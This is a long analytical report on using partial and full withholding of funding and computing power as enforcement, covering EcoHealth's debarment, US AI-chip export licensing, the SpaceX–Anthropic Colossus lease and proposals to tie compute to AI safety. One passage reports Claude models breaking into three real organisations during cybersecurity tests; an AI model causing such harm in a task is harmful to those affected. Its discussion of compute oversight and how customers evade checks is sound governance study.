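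NIH restarted the grant that spring on narrower terms. These barred EcoHealth from working with the Wuhan institute, collecting new bat samples or experimenting on live viruses of the kind in dispute, and required closer financial checks. This was the first fair test of a partial measure, because EcoHealth could meet all these conditions. The arrangement lasted about a year, and no breach of the terms became public in that time.

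In May 2024, two weeks after a hostile hearing in the House of Representatives, the health department suspended all of EcoHealth's federal funding and proposed to debar it. The department relied mainly on the old lapses: the late report, the mouse experiment, the missing notebooks and poor oversight of Wuhan. EcoHealth said it strongly disagreed and would refute each allegation. In January 2025 the department debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. It had already debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years.

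The department could reasonably argue that an organisation that had supervised risky work so badly should not receive more public money. But NIH had given EcoHealth new conditions to meet, and a year later the department imposed the full penalty for conduct that came before them. This was a poor incentive, because another grantee in the same position might conclude that complying with extra conditions brings little benefit.

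### Five-year bans in biological research

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more infectious or more harmful. It ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy.

The order also strengthened the penalties in future grants. If a researcher breaks the rules, the government can treat the breach as the institution's own, revoke its current federal funding immediately, and exclude it from federal life-science grants for up to five years. If one laboratory broke the rules on a $500,000 project, a university that receives $400 million a year in such grants could lose $2 billion over five years, or 4,000 times the value of the project.

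A penalty of that size gives the university a strong reason to supervise its laboratories, if it believes the government would stop its cancer research over a virus experiment. The words "up to" allow a shorter ban. The penalty also gives a university that discovers a breach itself a reason to keep quiet, as Ugandan officials had after donors punished them for a theft they had reported.

False alarms are a further risk, because scientists disagree about which experiments count as dangerous. In the summer of 2025, NIH identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the order, including some on tuberculosis, and told researchers to suspend work. The White House missed its early September 2025 deadline for the new policy, so universities faced a five-year ban under a definition the government had not finished writing.

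## Export licences for AI chips: access tied to security checks

A government can attach conditions to private sales as well as to its own funding. The United States requires a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries, mainly to keep the chips from foreign armies and spy agencies. A company such as Nvidia sells the chips, and the government decides whether the company may ship them.

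The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. An application names the buyer, the chips, the quantity and the intended use. BIS can approve it with conditions, such as reports and inspections. For some destinations BIS starts from a presumption of denial and refuses almost everything, while for others it reviews applications case by case. A buyer that wants more chips later therefore has a reason to follow the terms for those it already has.

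If the buyer breaks those terms, BIS can refuse the next licence. It can also impose something close to a full cutoff by putting the buyer on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for a wide range of American goods and seldom get one.

### Validated end users

Individual licences take time, so BIS lets some trusted buyers, called validated end users, receive approved goods without one. The programme first covered companies in China and India. In October 2024 BIS extended it to data centres in countries that needed a licence for AI chips but were not under an American arms embargo.

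Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), a data centre had to list its current and likely customers and disclose any dealings with organisations under American sanctions. It also had to describe its guards, its cybersecurity and how much compute its uses required. Its government had to assure the American government that the country would use the technology safely and securely. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then reviewed the application and considered the applicant's record of complying with export rules and its ability to prevent misuse.

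An approved data centre had to report every six months on the chips it held, how it used them and who its customers were. It also had to let American officials in for on-site reviews. BIS could therefore notice a lapse without waiting for the next order.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the status "entirely or in part", for example by dropping one site from the approval. The rule did not tie particular lapses to particular penalties. A data centre that lost its status could presumably still apply for individual licences, as a rejected applicant could. If so, losing the status would mostly mean delay and uncertainty, unless BIS refused the licences too.

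The rule also freed buyers from the conditions on chips they already held if those chips no longer needed a licence, although BIS could still review the old records. Washington would therefore lose much of its leverage over past as well as future shipments if it relaxed its controls.

BIS expected only about ten applications. It abolished the data-centre programme in November 2026 (Steptoe, *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements*, 2026).

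### Samsung and SK Hynix lose their standing permission

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips at factories in China. As validated end users, they could bring in American chipmaking equipment without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this permission on 31 December. It called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but did not accuse Samsung or SK Hynix of breaking its terms.

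BIS said it would license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or technology upgrades. News agencies reported in late December that it had approved both companies' equipment shipments for 2026 under annual licences. The factories kept working, but their owners now have to apply every year, which lets Washington regularly decide whether to continue access, as a lender does before releasing each tranche of a loan.

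Like the American grants that agencies end over changed priorities, the decision weakened the reward for compliance, since neither company had a publicised lapse.

### Country caps that never applied

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that access depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the security terms the recipient had accepted.

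The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each could receive the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. Companies that met strict security standards could become validated end users and receive separate, larger allowances.

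A company with an allowance of 100,000 chips that lost its status after receiving 60,000 would have kept those chips but lost its claim to the other 40,000. It could then have applied for a share of the national cap, competing with every other buyer in the country. This penalty was partial, but it could still have been severe if the national cap was nearly used up.

Nobody faced that penalty, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. The administration said the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The second objection is partly fair, because the caps restricted countries that had done nothing wrong.

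BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that BIS had no new controls on chip exports or data-centre services ready when it withdrew the old ones. Companies that had already spent money to meet the security standards got no allowance in return.

### Batches for the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, two companies with close ties to their governments. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

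Both countries wanted far more chips. The Emirates and the United States had announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the campus's planned power. G42 therefore had a strong reason to follow the rules for the first batch. The incentive shrinks as the campus fills up, because the buyer keeps the chips it has received and has fewer still to come.

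After a lapse, the department could delay the next batch, reduce it or refuse it. The announcement did not specify which, so the buyers could not predict how the department would respond to a late report or an unapproved customer. Refusing to license any more chips would also hurt American companies, because OpenAI and others plan to use the Abu Dhabi campus.

The department then changed the terms twice in 2026. In July it loosened its controls on the Emirates. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the change opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips without a licence. The department can't threaten to refuse future licences to a buyer that doesn't need them.

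In November BIS introduced a new licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The obvious way to penalise those organisations now is to remove them from the preapproved list. It is unclear whether the requirement or the exception was related to how well Emirati buyers had kept to their terms.

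### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level, provided the exporter could certify that a list of conditions were met.

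| Condition | When it matters |
|---|---|
| China's total is no more than half of what US customers have received of the same chip, measured in processing power | When the exporter applies |
| Sales to China do not delay American orders | Until shipment |
| An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | Before export |
| No military or weapons programme uses the chips, in person or remotely | As long as the chips work |
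| The buyer screens its remote customers | As long as it rents out the chips |
| A buyer that rents out the chips does not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission | After training |

American officials can check the first three before the chips leave the country, while the others depend mostly on what the buyer does in China afterwards. The rule did not require the half-yearly reports or on-site reviews that BIS had wanted from validated data centres, though BIS could add such terms to an individual licence.

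Unlike a variable tranche, the volume limit doesn't change when a buyer breaks its terms. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could export up to 500,000 to China, even if one Chinese buyer had broken its terms. BIS would have to punish that buyer by refusing its next application. If an exporter leaves out the certification, BIS reviews the application under the old presumption of denial, which usually means no chips at all.

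The rule has a milder sanction for problems with testing. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time, for any reason. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they choose another qualified one, which is fairly easy.

None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models that buyers train. A Chinese company could meet all of them without ever testing its model for dangerous abilities, and the same was true of a validated data centre. The diffusion rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This was meant to control who obtained the weights, and the rule set no safety standards for the models.

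### Beijing's own restrictions

In March 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Washington had approved only a small number of H200s for sale to China and that the company had no revenue from them yet, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By May ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chips, but none had received any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* attributes the delay to guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

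By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping the chips there had probably already used up their licences. If so, Beijing had more say than Washington over what happened to them next.

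In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, so most of the stock in Hong Kong was probably not part of those sales.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of exports to China, had lost his position as chief executive the week before. The company also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Beijing's import limits are at least as likely to explain the halt as these changes at the company. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had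 largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

The threat to withhold the next shipment is weak when the buyer's government does not want the chips. The 25 per cent charge may weaken the threat further, because the US government now loses revenue when it refuses a sale. Applying the charge to the full $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million in one quarter.

### Sold chips and rented compute

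A chip keeps working after the sale, even if the buyer breaks the licence conditions. The exporter's government can punish the buyer, but it usually can't get the chip back or turn it off. Suppliers have much more control when they rent out compute, because the chips stay in their data centres.

| | Sold chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Partial withholding | Send fewer chips next time | Reduce the customer's current capacity |
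| Full cutoff | Send no more chips | Close the customer's account |
| Evidence of a lapse | Reports and inspections | The provider's own usage and billing records |
| What the customer keeps | The chips, and any models trained on them | Any models it has already copied elsewhere |

A seller has some influence after delivery because chips fail and need replacing, and data centres want software updates. American rules also forbid companies to service equipment they know was exported illegally. But these measures work slowly. A buyer that lost 5 per cent of its chips each year and could not replace them would still have about 86 per cent after three years. Old software would also keep running, though it might not support newer models as well.

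Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended that the US government use this difference. They argued that a cloud provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage, and can already see from its billing how much compute each customer uses. They opposed a general ban on renting to Chinese companies because they thought it would send customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own capacity. They wanted providers to check their largest customers and refuse the dangerous ones.

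Their argument shows that a partial cut in rented compute is technically easy. A provider could reduce a customer's allocation from 10,000 chips to 8,000 within a day and restore it once the customer had fixed the lapse. The provider might not do so, however, because it would lose rent on the 2,000 idle chips unless another customer took them.

### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

Washington has less control over foreign-owned data centres abroad. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes this to data centres there renting capacity to Chinese companies that could not legally buy the chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

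Since 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals the full capacity of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator can't avoid the requirement by splitting the work between linked sites.

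The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. If the operator later starts renting too much capacity to Chinese companies, it needs permission to continue, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat behind this cure period is still mainly the loss of future chips, which matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs than to one that plans to expand.

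The operator must also prove that it is following the rules. If it won't give its supplier enough information about who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier then needs a licence for the shipment, even if the operator has no Chinese customers.

BIS also added licence requirements for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of chips being diverted to someone other than the approved buyer. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status under the export rules. BIS has not said how much evasion would trigger each penalty. Like Cambodia's national garment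 bonus, such measures would penalise careful companies for other companies' carelessness.

Some companies may already be in breach without knowing it. BIS now says its 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, and Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that broke the rule to come forward. A company that relied on the earlier advice about computing services could reasonably feel it was being punished for breaking a condition it had never seen.

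### Diversion and enforcement

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department made public a case against a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The case confirms large-scale smuggling, but one prosecution can't show what share of all chips were smuggled. Importing countries also appear to be paying more attention. Days before BIS published its November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

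It is even harder to tell how well approved buyers keep to their licence terms. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders hear about arrests and new Entity List entries but may never learn that BIS reduced a buyer's next shipment over a late report. Full cutoffs may therefore look more common in the public record, relative to partial withholding, than they are.

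The credibility of the new rule depends partly on how much it costs American companies. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, Nvidia can sell withheld chips elsewhere, much as aid agencies could redirect withheld money under Svensson's plan. Carrying out the threat to withhold chips would cost more if supply caught up with demand.

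The rule could also face legal and political challenges. WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. They also note that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. China has promised countermeasures but has not specified them. A data centre with large Chinese customers may therefore apply for a licence and keep serving them for as long as it can, in case Washington changes the terms again.

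## The Colossus lease: a stated right to take back computing power

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would rent the whole capacity of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had earlier absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, so it also owns Grok, a competitor of Claude.

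Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make AI good for humanity. SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the posts. On its face, this ties a full cutoff to safety. The owner of a data centre can carry out a cutoff far more easily than a government that has already let the chips leave the country.

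### Whether the right is in the contract

The press release did not mention the right, and Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026) found it unclear whether the contract included it. Both companies have since described the lease in the prospectuses for their stock market listings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) summarize Anthropic's prospectus. Both report that either side can end the lease for any reason after a notice period, and neither mentions any other way to end it, such as a right to terminate over harm.

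A prospectus summarises a contract and can leave terms out. SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 described a lease running to May 2029 that either side could end on 90 days' notice. On 28 May Musk wrote that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days, as CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reported. Four days later SpaceX amended the prospectus to say that either side could give notice only after the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk had revealed a term that the original prospectus omitted. Campbell argues in *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* that the prospectus should have included it from the start.

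His post about harm could likewise describe a real clause, or it could be a remark with no legal force. If it has no legal force, SpaceX would presumably break the contract by taking the chips back before the notice right began.

### What the two companies agreed

Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and its larger neighbour, Colossus II, for a total of about $44 billion to $46 billion. By October the companies had signed a much larger deal. In its 26 October prospectus, Anthropic put its spending at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Monthly spending would be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, expected in December.

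Either side can give 90 days' notice to leave, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. The filing gives only the months, so the earliest the first agreement could end is between April and the start of May, and the second between the end of May and the end of June. Anthropic kept these terms in its amended prospectus of 10 November, so the $120.5 billion is a maximum, and the total would be lower if either company left early.

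SpaceX offers similar terms to other customers. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. The short notice is therefore unlikely to be a safety measure aimed at Anthropic. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short notice, and that "we might need it back" if compute became very scarce.

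### Contracts without an easy exit

Anthropic's agreements with its three large cloud providers are much harder to leave.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Reported end | Reported way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | The same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
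| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from January and March 2027 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum cloud spending figures. The end dates and exit terms come from an earlier confidential draft, described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google, it must pay the difference.

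The Microsoft exception uses a standard commercial term, "uncured material breach". A breach is material if it is serious enough to defeat much of the purpose of the contract, and uncured if the party at fault has not fixed it in the time allowed. Musk's statement sets no such threshold and allows no time to fix the problem. But the Microsoft clause protects Anthropic from a failure by Microsoft, and does not give Microsoft a right to leave because Claude has caused harm.

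These contracts protect Anthropic from a supplier that changes its mind, but they also make it pay for compute it may not need. A supplier that has promised capacity until 2036 can hardly threaten to withdraw it over a missed safety test, unless the contract allows that. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with compute while developing rival models, but SpaceX has made the shortest commitment of these competitors.

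### A condition with one judge

Musk's statement does not define harm, which could mean a catastrophe or a single crime committed with Claude's help. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the company's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of giving AI autonomy. The three organisations were harmed, but few people would call that harm to humanity.

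There is no report that SpaceX reclaimed any compute over these incidents, and by October it had agreed to supply much more. Musk may not have thought the incidents justified reclaiming it, SpaceX may have wanted the rent, or the right may not exist. Anthropic can't tell from this how SpaceX would respond to a worse incident.

Misuse by customers raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that violated its usage policy. Many of these violations may have been harmless, but a landlord looking for a reason to invoke a vague clause would have plenty to cite.

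The condition also depends on outcomes, which Anthropic only partly controls. Models could cause harm despite a developer's careful testing, and a careless developer might cause no visible harm for years.

Willison assumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. In February Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but in May, after spending time with the company's senior staff, he said he was impressed. Anthropic had presumably changed little in between. SpaceX's shareholders couldn't easily overrule Musk, because he controls the outcome of their votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

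A competitor's threat to take back compute is also weaker because the competitor might want the compute for itself. The threat gives Anthropic a reason to behave safely only if doing so makes it less likely to lose the compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss would cost Anthropic $10 billion. Anthropic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of this within a year if its AI causes serious harm, and a 15 per cent chance even if it doesn't, because Musk might want the chips for Grok. Avoiding serious harm then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which reduces Anthropic's expected loss by $500 million. If SpaceX would reclaim the chips only in response to serious harm, avoiding it would reduce the expected loss by $2 billion.

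The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years. He attributed the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind. More safety testing by Anthropic would do little to reduce that risk.

### What SpaceX would lose

In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer provided about $5.03 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue, or 34.5 per cent, up from 19.5 per cent in the second quarter. An anonymous source told Bloomberg in late October that the customer is Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

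Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue is likely to grow. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's revenue if the company's other income stayed at the third-quarter level. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the two tenants together already provide more than half. A company that had just sold shares to the public would find it hard to explain giving up so much income over a disputed incident.

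In June SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, that the capacity Anthropic leases "would easily be redeployed" to other customers or to SpaceX's own models. If that is right, the threat to take it back is fairly credible. Aid agencies often keep paying because the withheld money has no other use, whereas SpaceX could find another use for the data centre.

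But SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence. Companies have to file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and SpaceX was explaining why it had not filed this one. The rent was also lower then, at $1.25 billion a month. Finding tenants for $3.1 billion a month is harder, and if it took two months, SpaceX would lose $6.2 billion, more than the unnamed customer paid in the third quarter.

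Anthropic would also lose a great deal. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion under short-term compute commitments. It doesn't name the short-term supplier, but the $5.0 billion nearly matches SpaceX's income from its largest customer. If SpaceX supplied most of this compute, a full cutoff could remove nearly half of Anthropic's compute by cost. The share by capacity would be smaller, because short-term compute is significantly more expensive, according to Anthropic.

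Even so, Anthropic would keep its models and could run them on its other suppliers' machines. Taking back Colossus would slow Anthropic down and might force it to turn customers away, but could not by itself stop a dangerous model.

### Why a harm clause may be unnecessary

From 2027 SpaceX will be able to end the lease without giving a reason, so it won't have to prove that Claude harmed anyone or defend its definition of harm in court. Anthropic is also likely to keep paying during the notice period, so SpaceX would collect up to $9.3 billion while it looked for new tenants. On this reading, Musk's statement adds nothing to a right SpaceX already has, and his critics should worry instead about the clause that lets SpaceX end the lease without a reason.

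The argument does not cover the months before the notice rights begin. Until then, a harm clause could be the only way for SpaceX to take the chips back while Anthropic keeps its side of the contract. That period is now longer, because the June terms would have allowed notice from about August 2026. A harm clause would also be faster, and 90 days would be a long time to keep supplying a model that was doing serious damage.

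SpaceX could also use notice as a partial penalty. Because Anthropic has separate agreements, SpaceX could end one and keep the other. It could also give notice after a lapse and offer to withdraw it if Anthropic fixed the problem within the 90 days, making the notice period a cure period. However, the published terms would not oblige SpaceX to honor that offer.

Anthropic can also end the lease, which limits what SpaceX can demand. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity before any other, because it is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with chips it leases directly. In November, an unconfirmed note of a meeting with analysts circulated on X, saying the lease would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

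Replacement capacity may arrive late. Commitments worth about $213.8 billion depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or can still be terminated, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027. SpaceX's influence may therefore be greatest in the first half of 2027, when it can give notice and Anthropic has few other sources of computing power.

### What a graded version would have to specify

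Some researchers want cloud providers to enforce safety rules, and a lease is an obvious place to write them down. The right-hand column below is an invented example of how a lease could include such rules.

| Question | Musk's statement | A possible graded clause |
|---|---|---|
| What is a lapse? | "Actions that harm humanity" | Releasing a model without agreed tests, or failing to report a serious incident within three days |
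| Who decides? | Presumably Musk | An auditor whom both companies accept |
| How long does Anthropic have to repair it? | No period given | 30 days, or none in an emergency |
| How much compute does it lose? | Apparently all of it | 5 per cent, then 20 per cent, then all |
| When does it get the compute back? | No rule given | Within a week after the auditor confirms the repair |

The clause would also have to specify who pays for the withheld chips. At full delivery, 5 per cent of the capacity rents for $155 million a month. If Anthropic stopped paying for it, SpaceX would lose that money and might overlook the lapse. If Anthropic kept paying, SpaceX could train Grok on chips that its rival was paying for, which would give it a reason to look for lapses. One solution is to bar SpaceX from using the chips itself, have it rent them to someone else, and credit the rent to Anthropic. SpaceX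 would then not profit from reporting a lapse, and would lose little money if it acted on one.

The companies would also have to agree on which work to interrupt. Withholding compute from training would delay Anthropic's next model without interrupting service to its customers. That suits a lapse in testing, but it wouldn't stop a released model from causing harm. In that case, the auditor might need the power to immediately stop SpaceX's machines from running the model, regardless of what percentage the scale sets.

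A small cut might not affect Anthropic's work much if it could rent the missing 5 per cent elsewhere. If compute were scarce, the cut would disrupt its work more, but SpaceX would also have more reason to want the chips for itself.

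## Proposals to tie computing power and funding to AI safety practices

Musk was speaking as a supplier of computing power about one customer. Since 2023, researchers have proposed broader schemes in which governments would set safety conditions and compute suppliers would help enforce them. The schemes would apply to any developer large enough to train a frontier model. Most of the proposals give more detail on how to detect a lapse than on how much compute a developer should lose for it.

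### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud providers be required to verify the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, much as banks must for their customers. The US government would set the compute threshold and describe what makes a customer high-risk. Providers already count the chip-hours they bill, so they can estimate when a customer passes the threshold. They would report customers who fit the high-risk description, and the government could require them to refuse service to those customers.

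*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers also enforce safety rules. A provider could refuse to start a large training run until the developer had notified the government or obtained its approval. If a developer broke the rules, the provider could close its account, slow its access, reduce its compute, stop the job that caused concern or charge a fine. A regulator could decide whether a developer had broken the rules, or the provider could decide if the breach was of its own terms of service. The penalties short of closing the account are useful, but a working rule would still have to match each one to a kind of violation.

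Governments have adopted parts of these ideas. In October 2023 President Biden ordered cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues hoped to extend this to American customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 revived customer checks, though the checks concern where a customer is based. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess risks and report serious incidents for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that American and European regulators have relied on developers' own figures for compute use.

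Compute providers can measure and cut off a customer's computing power, and they can usually tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. But they can't tell whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities unless they look at the customer's code and data, which customers want to keep private. A provider can therefore enforce a safety condition, but someone else has to find out whether the customer met it.

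Even the simpler checks produce false alarms. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of them training runs, and the software is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds. It would flag about 48 training runs and 48 other jobs, so half its alarms would be false. Closing an account after each alarm would be reckless. Heim and colleagues suggest asking the customer for an explanation, as a bank does about a suspicious transfer, or limiting the job until someone has investigated.

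A customer can also avoid checks by splitting its work among several providers, moving to a country with weaker rules or buying its own chips. The proposal covers companies that use their own data centres, but they would have to report themselves.

### Tiers of access

Commercial suppliers already give different customers different amounts of access. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's six usage tiers, where customers qualify for the higher tiers once they have paid between $5 and $1,000. Google asks customers for explicit consent before they use certain advanced models. A supplier could use tiers like OpenAI's to reward safety practices.

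A public computing programme could also tie computing power to safety practices. In a hypothetical example, a national programme gives a university laboratory 10,000 chip-hours once it has proved its identity, 100,000 if it accepts security inspections, and a million if an outside auditor approves its safety tests. The agency running the programme decides which tier applies. A laboratory that fails its audit drops to the middle tier until it passes again.

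Although the penalty is partial withholding, a laboratory that fails one audit loses 90 per cent of its compute. Smaller steps between the tiers would make the penalty more proportionate. The agency could give the withheld hours to the next applicant, so it would lose little by enforcing its rules. It would have much less influence over frontier developers, which buy or rent far more compute than a public programme could offer.

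### Chips that need a new licence

Under American export rules, a buyer keeps its chips even if it breaks the conditions of sale. Some engineers want to change this by designing chips that need a digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically. In one design, thousands of small circuits on the chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. If no new licence arrives before the allowance runs out, the circuits stop essential parts of the chip from working.

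Another design lets the chip continue at 1 per cent of its normal performance. This is close to a full cutoff in practice, because a training run that should take a month would take more than eight years. A regulator could probably withhold computing power more precisely by issuing a smaller allowance, for example enough for 80 per cent of the chip's usual work.

Licences that expire would also make the threat more credible. A lender has to decide to refuse a tranche while officials face pressure to pay, whereas with these chips the penalty takes effect if the regulator does nothing. But a technical fault or a quarrel between governments could then shut down a developer that had done nothing wrong. Some designers would require several governments to approve each licence. Requiring all of them to approve would let any one government turn off the chips by withholding its approval, while requiring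 all of them to agree to a shutdown would let any one government protect a favoured developer.

No working prototype of this kind of metering existed when Ansari reviewed the proposals in April 2026. One estimate is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Older chips would keep working without a licence.

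### Thresholds in a treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and decision-making. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

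Some of the reviewed proposals have several thresholds. In one, only a joint international laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could train a model using more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. This would be strict, since the ban would start at only two and a half times the EU's threshold for closer supervision. The limits depend on the size of the model, so careful and careless developers would face the same ones.

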